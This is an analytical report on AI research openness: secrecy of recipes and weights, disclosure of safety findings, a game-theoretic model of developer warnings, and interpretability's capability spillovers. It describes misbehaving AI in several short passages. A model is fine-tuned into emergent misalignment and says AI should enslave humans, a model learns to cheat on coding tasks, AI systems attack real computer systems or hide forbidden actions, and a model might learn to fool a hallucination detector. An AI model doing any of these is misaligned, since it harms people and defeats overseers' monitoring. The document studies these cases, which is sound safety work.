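How long secrecy delays an organization depends on its fastest other way of obtaining the recipe. In this case, the delay is three times as long for the university as for the frontier rival, because the rival has researchers working on the same problem and money to hire more. A developer that withholds a recipe to preserve its lead may therefore delay academics more than its closest competitor.

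Withholding the recipe for o1 delayed DeepSeek by at most about four months, assuming that DeepSeek could have used it immediately. Most other readers got a recipe at about the same time, because DeepSeek published its own. OpenAI may have kept an advantage from details that DeepSeek never discovered. It may also have gained time by keeping the work secret before September 2024, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

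A policy of withholding many results could achieve more than withholding one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the spread of knowledge by assuming that a follower closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by learning from the leader. Suppose the follower's own research moves at half the leader's speed. The leader's advantage then settles at:

lead in months = (1 − 0.5) ÷ fraction closed each month

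If the follower closes 10% of the gap each month, the lead settles at 5 months. If secrecy cuts this to 5%, the lead grows slowly toward 10 months and is only about 7.3 months after a year. A year of fairly effective secrecy would therefore add a little over two months to the lead. The percentages are again invented, and a follower that relied more on published work would lose more time.

Keeping secrets is also difficult. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the protection of algorithmic secrets among the problems researchers still need to solve. On computer security, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) accepts that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but says it is risky to rely on this as the main protection. Similarly, a safety plan that needs a six-month lead is fragile if the lead could be lost when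 an employee moves to a competitor.

The case for withholding a dangerous model's weights is stronger than the case for withholding the recipe for training it. A criminal group usually cannot hire a frontier researcher or pay for a large training run, so it may have to wait until someone else releases a comparable model. Barnett and Scher warn that openly releasing highly capable models would greatly increase the risk from such groups, for example by helping them develop biological weapons. A developer also cannot take weights back once people have downloaded them. Withholding the weights might delay a well-funded rival by only a few months if it is about to train a similar model anyway.

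## Publishing safety findings and warnings

Suppose researchers publish their discovery that a popular AI model reveals other customers' data near the end of very long conversations. The model's developer can retrain it or add a filter. A bank that uses the model can limit the length of conversations or find another supplier. Other researchers can test whether competing models have the same fault, and a regulator can require developers to check for it. But a thief can also try to steal data this way before any of them acts.

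Unless a model's weights are public, only its developer can remove a fault from the model itself. A few frontier developers are therefore the main direct users of many safety findings, as expected from the argument about concentrated capacity. But a large firm that acts on a finding can protect the millions of people who use its model, while action by small developers alone might protect hardly anyone.

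### When a safety method leads to faster releases

A published safety method lets every developer that can use it make models safe with less work. If a method cuts the extra work of making a new model controllable from six months to two, a developer with a three-month lead can do that work and still release first. A developer with a nine-month lead would have done the work anyway, so it can release an equally safe model four months earlier.

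The developer with the short lead uses the saving for safety, while the one with the long lead uses it to release its model earlier. An earlier release gives everyone else less time to prepare and lets the developer start on its next model sooner, though the release is no more dangerous in itself. If a method cuts the chance of a serious accident from 10% to 5% per release, but developers release two models a year instead of one, the yearly chance falls only from 10% to 9.75%. With three releases a year, it rises to about 14%.

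Developers are likely to choose speed when a law, a contract or their own policy sets a level of safety and they gain nothing by exceeding it. They are more likely to choose safety when competition has been forcing them to skip safety work they wanted to do.

Missing safeguards can also hold back a release altogether. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, and said it needed better safeguards before it could offer such capable models widely. Two months later it released a version to the public (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026). Better safeguards can therefore bring a powerful model to market sooner, which helps customers but also removes a reason to wait.

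### From a small team to the large developers

Emergent misalignment shows how a safety finding can spread. Betley and colleagues (2025), a small team outside the large AI companies, described it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

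The team did not need to train a large model of its own, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service. Other groups could repeat the experiment on open-weight models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama on risky financial data, and the share of misaligned answers rose from zero to about 41%. They then steered the model towards honesty by adjusting its internal activity as it wrote, which reduced the share to between 21% and 24%.

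Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for ways to predict or prevent emergent misalignment. A model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Changing the training schedule did not help. They found no run that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better in general.

Large companies could take the finding further. OpenAI researchers examined GPT-4o's internal activity and found patterns associated with a "toxic persona". They also found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore the model. Anthropic researchers showed that a similar problem could arise when a model learned to cheat on coding tasks used in the company's own training. An outside group could not have done either study on those systems without the companies' help.

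The small team made the discovery, but the companies had the models and training systems to investigate its causes. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity. Both companies published their follow-up work, so outsiders learned from it too. Attackers probably gained less, because someone who wants a harmful model can simply train it on harmful material. However, someone who supplies training data to others could use the finding to do damage less visibly.

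### Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe proposed a framework for deciding when publication does more to help people cause harm than to help people prevent it. For attackers, it has two main factors:

- **Whether they would get the knowledge anyway.** They might discover it themselves or learn it from one another.
- **Whether they can absorb and apply it.** This depends on whether they would read and understand the research, whether it contains everything they need, and whether they can turn defensive knowledge into an attack.

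The same two factors apply to defenders, along with three more:

- **How many more people would work on a solution** after publication.
- **Whether an effective solution exists.** Some weaknesses are part of a system's basic design.
- **How hard it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it.**

The more harm is at stake, the more the result matters, whether it is good or bad. A flaw in Facebook's website, for example, matters more than the same flaw in a small website.

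Defenders can therefore have plenty of absorptive capacity and still be unable to protect themselves. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Building owners could understand this, but the only complete solution was to replace the locks.

The table applies the framework to a flaw in a widely used program and to a prompt that gets around a chatbot's refusals.

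| Factor | Software flaw | Weakness in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often, since programs have many flaws | Often, since anyone can try different wording |
| Can attackers apply it? | Only with the skill to exploit it, unless someone supplies the code | Usually, by copying the words |
| Would defenders know already? | Often not | They may know the general problem but not the wording |
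| Will more people work on it? | The program's maintainers and security firms | The developer and outside researchers |
| Is there an effective solution? | Usually, and often within weeks | The developer can block the wording, but similar ones may still work |
| Can it reach everyone? | Mostly, through automatic updates | At once on the developer's own service, but not on downloaded copies |

Publishing a software flaw after its maintainers have had time to fix it usually helps defenders. The benefit is less clear for a chatbot's weakness. If the developer runs the model itself and can fix the fault, a short delay before publication gives defenders most of the benefit. If people have downloaded the weights, nobody can make them install a corrected version, and a published prompt that exploits the weakness may work on old copies for years.

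Defensive research can also help attackers. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the fake news generator Grover, reports that after Grover's detector removed the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Someone with a copy of the detector could use it to choose articles that would get through, so releasing a detector freely could partly defeat its purpose.

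Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They were mainly thinking of AI that exploits society rather than software. For example, criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which nobody can patch. Their conclusion applies less well to a fault in a hosted model, which the developer can correct for all users at once.

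AI has also weakened the usual case for disclosing software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. The model could also write exploits for known flaws that many users had not yet patched. If attackers have such a model, they need much less expertise to exploit published flaws, and defenders have less time to install a fix.

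### What Anthropic disclosed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

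Anthropic gave defenders access to the model first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Google, a rival frontier developer, could therefore use the model itself. In October, Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

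In the announcement, Anthropic published the model's test scores and explained a few flaws that maintainers had already fixed. For others, Carlini and colleagues published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that would later prove they had the details when they published it. They planned to reveal each flaw once the disclosure process was complete, at most 135 days after reporting it. The announcement showed the public that the danger was real, and competitors could also learn from it what Anthropic's newest model could do.

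A week later, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defensive security work, and widened access to its existing security programme. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, Willison (2026) called the model OpenAI's apparent answer to Mythos but noted that the programme dated from February. Ding points out that whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's plans cannot be determined from public records.

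### How a warning can speed up a rival

Ding uses the Mythos announcement to motivate a mathematical model of two competing laboratories, A and B. Events happen in this order:

1. A finishes a safety test and privately learns whether its AI has a dangerous capability, whether its research has reached an important milestone, and how much it would cost to prepare a warning.
2. If A has found a danger, it either publishes proof or stays silent. It cannot fake a warning.
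3. After a warning, outside defenders take precautions, such as patching software. This lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt both laboratories.
4. B sees whether A has issued a warning, but not how advanced A is. It either keeps to its schedule or speeds up, for example by starting its next training run early.

If B speeds up after a warning, it gains:

v − c − h

Here, v is the commercial value of moving early, c is the cost of doing so, and h is the extra accident risk to B now that the danger is confirmed. The value v is higher when A has reached the milestone, because B then has more to lose by waiting and can still catch up.

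A gains b − k from a warning, where b is the benefit to A and k is what A gives up to prepare it. If B speeds up, A also loses K, which is larger when A is advanced and has a valuable lead to protect.

In Ding's worked example, v is 10 if A is advanced and 0 if it isn't, while c and h are both 3. B therefore gains 4 by speeding up if A is advanced and loses 6 if it isn't. On average, B gains from speeding up only if the chance that A is advanced is above 60%.

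Of the laboratories that find a danger, 70% are advanced, since more capable systems are more likely to be dangerous. If all of these laboratories gave warnings, B would always speed up. But when B speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other laboratory loses only 1, so advanced laboratories are more likely to stay silent. B therefore knows that a laboratory that gives a warning is less than 70% likely to be advanced.

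In equilibrium, neither laboratory can do better by changing its strategy alone. B speeds up just often enough to keep the chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory at exactly 60%, where B has no preference between speeding up and waiting. The probability that it speeds up is:

x = b ÷ T, up to a maximum of 1

T = K₁ + (1 − q) × u × (K₁ − K₀) ÷ (q − u)

K₁ is the loss to an advanced laboratory, K₀ is the loss to any other laboratory, q is the 70% share, and u is the 60% break-even point. The formula applies when q is greater than u; otherwise, B never speeds up. With these numbers, T is 6.6. If A's benefit from giving a warning is 4, B speeds up after 61% of warnings. An advanced laboratory gives a warning only if preparing it costs less than about 2.2, while the limit for any other laboratory is 3.4. If the cost is 3, an advanced laboratory would therefore give no warning,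 but another laboratory with the same evidence of danger would.

In this model, B believes every warning. The confirmed danger gives B a reason to be more careful, but what the warning implies about A's progress gives B a stronger reason to hurry.

### Why a larger reward can make things worse

Laboratories bear the burden of warning others but receive only part of the benefit, so a government might want to reward them for it. In Ding's example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders take precautions. If B speeds up, that adds 4 points, so a warning lowers the risk on average only if the chance of B speeding up is below 75%. The table is calculated from Ding's formulas.

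| Reward for a warning | Share of dangers A reports | Chance that B speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.7 | 13% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 21% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 4.2 | 26% | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 38% | 100% | +0.077 |

A small reward improves safety because A reports more dangers. A larger reward brings more warnings, but B speeds up so often that each warning does less good, and eventually the warnings do net harm. The changes are small because the danger exists in only a fifth of projects and A reports it in only some of them. Without warnings, the accident risk would be 3.6%.

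The reward leads advanced laboratories that had stayed silent to publish warnings. That would make a warning a stronger sign of progress, so B speeds up more often in response. This discourages some of those laboratories from publishing, and the chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory returns to 60%. A regulator who checked only the accuracy of warnings, or how advanced the laboratories publishing them were, would not notice that the race had become faster.

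In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce risk if A's only reason to give them is to prevent an accident, because A would not give a warning that it expected to make an accident more likely. If A has another reason, warnings no longer always reduce risk. A reward for warnings improves safety only when A would bear a fairly small share of the harm from an accident, because otherwise A would already give enough warnings out of self-interest.

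Requiring A to publish every danger would also backfire in the example, raising accident risk by 0.2 points, because B would know that 70% of warnings came from advanced laboratories and would always speed up. It works better to let A also warn defenders confidentially. With a reward of 3.25, adding a confidential channel cuts the chance that B speeds up after a public warning from 61% to 8%. Although the channel reaches fewer defenders, accident risk falls by 0.159 points, more than six times as much as with public warnings alone.

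### The charge of fear-based marketing

Publicity is one of the outside rewards that can remove the safety guarantee in Ding's model. In an interview on the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Altman runs a competing company, but independent writers made similar complaints. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

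The charge gained force when Anthropic released a public version in June. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathized with the cynics for this reason, but called the new model very impressive. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus compared the episode to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019. Several people involved in that decision later helped found Anthropic.

Anthropic's defenders had a good case that the danger was real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills (plausible range 3 to 13 months), mainly at exploiting flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reported a step up over earlier models, including significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

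The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 average, but they had also started spending much more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This evidence gives some support to Schneier, who denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws. But *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic had been most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, where the improvement was much clearer.

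Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues more broadly against the claim that AI companies invent dangers to sell their products. The companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI at 10% or higher. This is strong evidence that the companies did not make up the concern, but it does little to explain why Anthropic presented one model as it did.

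A true warning can still be good for business. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning about what AI can do also advertises its power. In Ding's model, Anthropic's sincerity matters less than how much it expected to gain from customers, investors and reputation. If those expected gains were large, its decision to warn people does not prove that the warning made them safer.

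### How well the model fits

Ding assumes that B learns from a warning only that a danger exists, so B has to guess how advanced A is. Anthropic published test scores, which made much of that guessing unnecessary. The same is probably true of most warnings about a new capability, because a developer has to show what the AI did. A more exact model would let A choose both whether to give a warning and how much to reveal about its progress.

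Another assumption in the model is that advanced laboratories have more reason to stay silent. But publicity may be worth most to a developer with an impressive product to sell. If an advanced laboratory's extra gain from publicity exceeded its extra loss from faster competition, it would give warnings more often than other laboratories, and B would have an even stronger reason to speed up. However, B could give up after hearing of A's progress if A's lead looked too large to overcome.

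B may not be able to speed up if it is already using all its chips and staff. A rival's response also isn't necessarily dangerous. OpenAI's wider access for security professionals was at least partly defensive, unlike bringing forward a training run. To test the model properly, a researcher would need to compare what developers did after a warning with what they had planned before it, and developers rarely publish those plans.

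The weakest assumption is that defenders act on the warning. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update described the main limit as how fast people could check, report and patch them. According to the security company VulnCheck's (2026) count, Anthropic had claimed 26,153 findings five months into the project, but only 202 had been fixed. Another 2,096 had reached the maintainers without a confirmed fix. The count may miss repairs that partners made privately to their own software, but it suggests that finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them.

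In Ding's example, if precautions lowered the chance of an accident by 1 percentage point instead of 3, a warning would help only if B sped up less than 25% of the time. If A had expected the 3-point reduction, the guarantee for unrewarded warnings would not necessarily hold, because it depends on A correctly predicting how much defenders will do.

Defenders also differ in how much they can fix. Microsoft and Google can assign engineers to a long list of flaws, while a volunteer who maintains a small program may struggle with a few, so the same report does not protect them equally. Money for repairs, or a tested patch attached to each report, could help the volunteer more than extra detail in a public warning.

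Finally, the model does not include attackers who learn from the warning. Anthropic withheld the details of unpatched flaws, but its announcement still showed that AI could find and exploit flaws in software that experts had checked for decades. Criminals could not use Mythos Preview, but they could look for similar flaws with other models. How much the announcement helped them depends on whether they would have learned this anyway, which is Shevlane and Dafoe's first question. Criminals probably would have learned it within months, because several developers were improving quickly at the same task. The warning therefore helped most the defenders who could use that time.

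## Publishing interpretability tools and other dual-use safety methods

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between a question and its answer. Developers can see every calculation a model makes, but they usually don't know what the calculations are for, because they come from training rather than an engineer's design. Researchers look for parts of the network that respond to a recognisable idea, such as fraud, and change those parts to see whether the model behaves differently. A developer could use this knowledge to catch a model that hides what it is doing. The same knowledge could help the developer find out why a model makes mistakes or wastes computing power, and then build a better one.

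A warning about a dangerous model can help rivals by showing them how far its developer has got. An interpretability paper might help them by explaining why their own models work.

### The debate over publishing

In April 2023, the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether interpretability findings could improve AI capabilities faster than they advance alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They thought there was no general answer, and that researchers should compare how much each piece of work would help alignment with how much it could help capabilities. They suggested showing work that could greatly improve capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations first, and publishing the rest widely.

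Hobbhahn and Chan accepted that most advances in AI had come from broad ideas and trial and error, and very few from interpretability. They did not find this very reassuring, because tools that explain models well enough to make them safe would probably also explain them well enough to improve them. The good record might only mean that the tools did not work yet. Hobbhahn and Chan also expected a few publications to account for most of the effect, so a researcher who has published five minor papers without doing harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

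Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, made a stronger case for secrecy in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. Soares supported interpretability research and guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve AI. But Soares expected that a field successful enough to make AI safe would find serious capability improvements first, and wanted researchers to stop publishing before then. They could still share results within a network of people from different organisations who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares acknowledged that secrecy would slow the research. Soares also thought it much more important to keep direct capability research private than interpretability research.

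One commenter replied that secrecy does more harm to tools than to ideas. Software such as PyTorch became good because thousands of people used it, complained about it and fixed small faults, and interpretability tools may need to improve the same way. The commenter would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models. This is a good argument for releasing software, but a weaker one for publishing a single insight that a large developer could apply immediately.

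Other researchers doubted that there was much danger. One challenged those who were worried to name a major advance that interpretability had decisively influenced, and said it had so far produced almost no capability externalities (unintended increases in AI capability caused by safety research). Several interpretability researchers thought choosing the right projects mattered more, since work that would do harm if published is usually not worth doing.

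Far more people work on capabilities than on safety, and the two sides also disagreed about what this implies. In the discussion of the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one commenter expected capabilities researchers to benefit more from any general insight because there are more of them. Another pointed out that this does not follow. If people already know many ways to make AI more capable, one more may add little, while the first workable approach to a safety problem could be very valuable.

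### From induction heads to Nvidia's models

The forum post discussed H3, an architecture that is the best-known example of interpretability research advancing capabilities as a side effect. Transformers use attention to compare each word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, but in 2022 they were worse than transformers at language.

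That year, Anthropic researchers published a study of "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. If a report has mentioned "Ms Okafor", an induction head helps the model write "Okafor" after the next "Ms". The researchers argued that this mechanism explained most of a transformer's ability to learn from the text it is processing.

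Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to find out what state space models lacked. They gave small models a string of symbols and asked which symbol had followed a special marker. In a related test, the models saw pairs such as a–2, c–4 and b–3 and had to give the number paired with a letter. They also trained larger models on web text and measured their perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step (lower is better).

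| Model | Recall after a marker | Recall from pairs | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 36% | 86% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 7% | 78% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare words across a text. They designed H3 to do both:

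output = Q ⊙ SSM₂(SSM₁(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, SSM₁ and SSM₂ are state space models, and ⊙ means multiplying matching numbers. Suppose the text contains a followed by 3. SSM₁ holds the previous symbol, so when 3 arrives, the layer can detect that it followed an a and pass it to SSM₂, which stores it. When a appears again, multiplying by Q retrieves the 3.

This strongly suggests that an interpretability finding helped researchers design a better model. But the table also shows that the new layer mattered much less once the model had some attention. H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3 points when neither used attention, but by only 0.2 when each had two attention layers.

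According to the forum post, this kind of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. A commenter added that, as far as they knew, no advance that researchers had credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew. That is no longer true. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) built on the design of H3, which Dao had also worked on. They again used an induction-heads task, this time to show that earlier state space models could not choose what to remember based on its content. Their model could, and it generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

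Nvidia now uses a later version of Mamba in large models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models built mostly from Mamba-2 layers and layers that use only some of their parameters at a time, with a few attention layers. Attention layers store more as a text gets longer, while Mamba-2 layers store a fixed amount. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion parameters. *Mambalaya* (2026) cites Mamba-based models released by other developers, including Mistral's Codestral Mamba, Jamba and Falcon Mamba.

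According to *CLASP* (2026), large hybrids of the two designs match or beat pure transformers on standard tests and are considerably cheaper to train and run, although they used to be worse at difficult reasoning. They also have security weaknesses that pure transformers lack. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Super model generated text 2.3 and 1.9 times as fast as two Qwen models in Nvidia's own tests. Some of that speed comes from lower-precision arithmetic and other techniques rather than the architecture.

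Interpretability deserves only part of the credit for these models. State space models existed before the induction-heads study, and Fu and colleagues also made them faster by writing better software for the chips. Nvidia's designs keep some attention, and H3's advantage nearly disappeared in models that did. Another group might have found the same weakness with a different test. Still, researchers who design hybrids continue to draw on this work. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) cites the induction-heads study and an interpretability workshop paper on how much attention a model needs to retrieve information.

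A mainly academic team could use the Anthropic study because the first experiments needed only small models. Nvidia then had the resources to apply the resulting designs at a much larger scale. It has also released weights, data and training recipes, so smaller developers can benefit without repeating that work. Outsiders do not know whether the leading closed models use anything similar.

### Training from human feedback

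Training from human feedback has had a much larger commercial effect than interpretability. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The main model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, released in 2022. Earlier language models mainly continued whatever text they received, and human feedback helped turn them into assistants that followed instructions.

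In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) explain why training a model to satisfy users also improves its capabilities. Users prefer smarter models, so this training tends to make a model more useful as well as better behaved. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that safety researchers could reduce the gain in capabilities by teaching models about lasting human values instead of users' preferences about tasks such as summarising or writing code.

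Paying people to compare answers is expensive, which at first favoured companies with money and many users. Other researchers have since found cheaper methods. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) describes a team that used GPT-4 to produce a dataset of more than a million pieces of feedback. Researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton simplified the reward calculation, tried it on open models, and reported that one of the resulting models was the strongest of its size. The method therefore spread well beyond the largest firms, although the team that built the dataset still depended on OpenAI's model.

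Training models with human feedback is the clearest case of a safety method that also greatly advanced capabilities, but this does not show that the researchers should have kept it secret. Developers also use human feedback to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and companies might have built chat products without it, for example by training models on well-written answers. Nvidia used human feedback for its Super model in 2026 but not for the smaller Lightning model, which suggests developers now have good substitutes for some purposes.

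### Interpretability in commercial models

AI companies have recently started to use interpretability on their own products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a commercial reason to do so. He argues that businesses avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. A tool that made a model reliable enough for a bank could be very profitable even if the model's test scores stayed the same.

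In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards solving practical problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes using interpretability to investigate why Claude behaved badly, including cases where AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. The team also wants to monitor Claude's internal activity, because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. This work is mainly about safety, but it also fixes faults in a product Anthropic sells.

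The startup Goodfire wants to use interpretability in model training. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, two of the company's leaders describe a detector that uses a model's internal activity to recognise when the model is making something up. Goodfire uses the detector both to steer the model as it writes and to reward it for accuracy in further training. But the model could learn to fool the detector and keep inventing facts. Goodfire's leaders accept that such techniques are immature and say developers probably should not use them on frontier models yet.

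OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. But Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which anyone can read, sets out the main ideas. If OpenAI was willing to pay anyway, it may have wanted the researchers' tacit knowledge, or simply their time.

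Cammarata's essay also describes the reverse effect, in which capabilities research accidentally made interpretability easier. In an early image-recognition model, researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same amount of data and a model of the same size, they could interpret 99% to 100% of them. Engineers had introduced those improvements to help networks learn.

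These examples show that companies expect to profit from interpretability, but not that it has made any frontier model much more capable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a research agenda, lists better training among the field's possible uses. The lack of capability externalities before 2023 is therefore a weaker guide to the future than it was during the original debate.

### Testing a method's effect on safety and capability

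Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers run two tests before claiming that a new method makes AI safer. The first measures how much the method improves performance on a particular safety goal, such as noticing unusual inputs. The second measures whether it also raises general capability, such as accuracy at classifying ordinary images. A method improves the balance between safety and capability if it makes a model safer than other equally capable models.

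Suppose models with a general score of 70 usually detect 60% of attempted frauds, and models with a score of 78 usually detect 72%. Researchers try two methods on a model that starts at 70.

| | General score | Frauds detected | Usual rate at that score | Improvement beyond the usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Method A | 70 | 72% | 60% | 12 points |
| Method B | 78 | 74% | 72% | 2 points |

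Method B detects more frauds, but a more capable model would have achieved nearly all of that improvement anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer method A, because greater capability can also make a model more dangerous. They reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study the risks of future systems, since many others are already advancing capabilities.

This test works well for a training method, because researchers can compare a model before and after using it. It would have missed the induction-heads study's effect on capabilities. Anthropic's researchers were explaining how existing transformers worked, which doesn't raise a model's score. The effect came when another team used the explanation to design something new. For findings of this kind, a researcher has to judge what readers could build, as Hobbhahn and Chan recommended.

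### When a safety score measures capability

Developers often report that a new model does better on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as honesty or fairness. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether those scores measure anything different from general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika were among the researchers. They used the following method:

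1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put all the tests on the same scale.
2. They used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the single combination of scores along which the models differed most. This explained 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means opposite rankings.

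They repeated the last step using training compute instead of capability. In every row of the table, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answers fit human preferences | 79% | 80% |
| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations | 82% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% | 83% |
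| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 89% | 92% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33% | 34% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated attacks on its safeguards | −28% | −9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% | −91% |

Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four safety benchmarks tracked general capability at least as closely as many capability tests do. Ren and colleagues found this problem in about half of the benchmarks they studied. A company could train a bigger model, report higher scores on these tests and present the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

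How strongly calibration correlates with accuracy can depend on how calibration is measured. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Another, which leaves out the part of the Brier score that rewards accuracy, had a correlation of only 20%.

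A high correlation does not mean that the safety property is unimportant, or that a particular method for improving it also improves capability. With 26 models, correlations between about −39% and 39% are hard to distinguish from zero. The study leaves out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks. The results are most useful for deciding which safety methods add something that developers would not get anyway. The firms with the most compute will probably improve on a test like QuALITY just by training larger models. They cannot rely on this to make their models resist attacks, so even they need published defences.

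### Who uses open models and tools

In 2024, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features. Ideally, each feature represents one idea, and most are inactive at any moment. In 2025, Anthropic released software for tracing which features led a model to its answer. It works on open-weight models, but outsiders cannot use it on Claude because Anthropic has not released Claude's weights.

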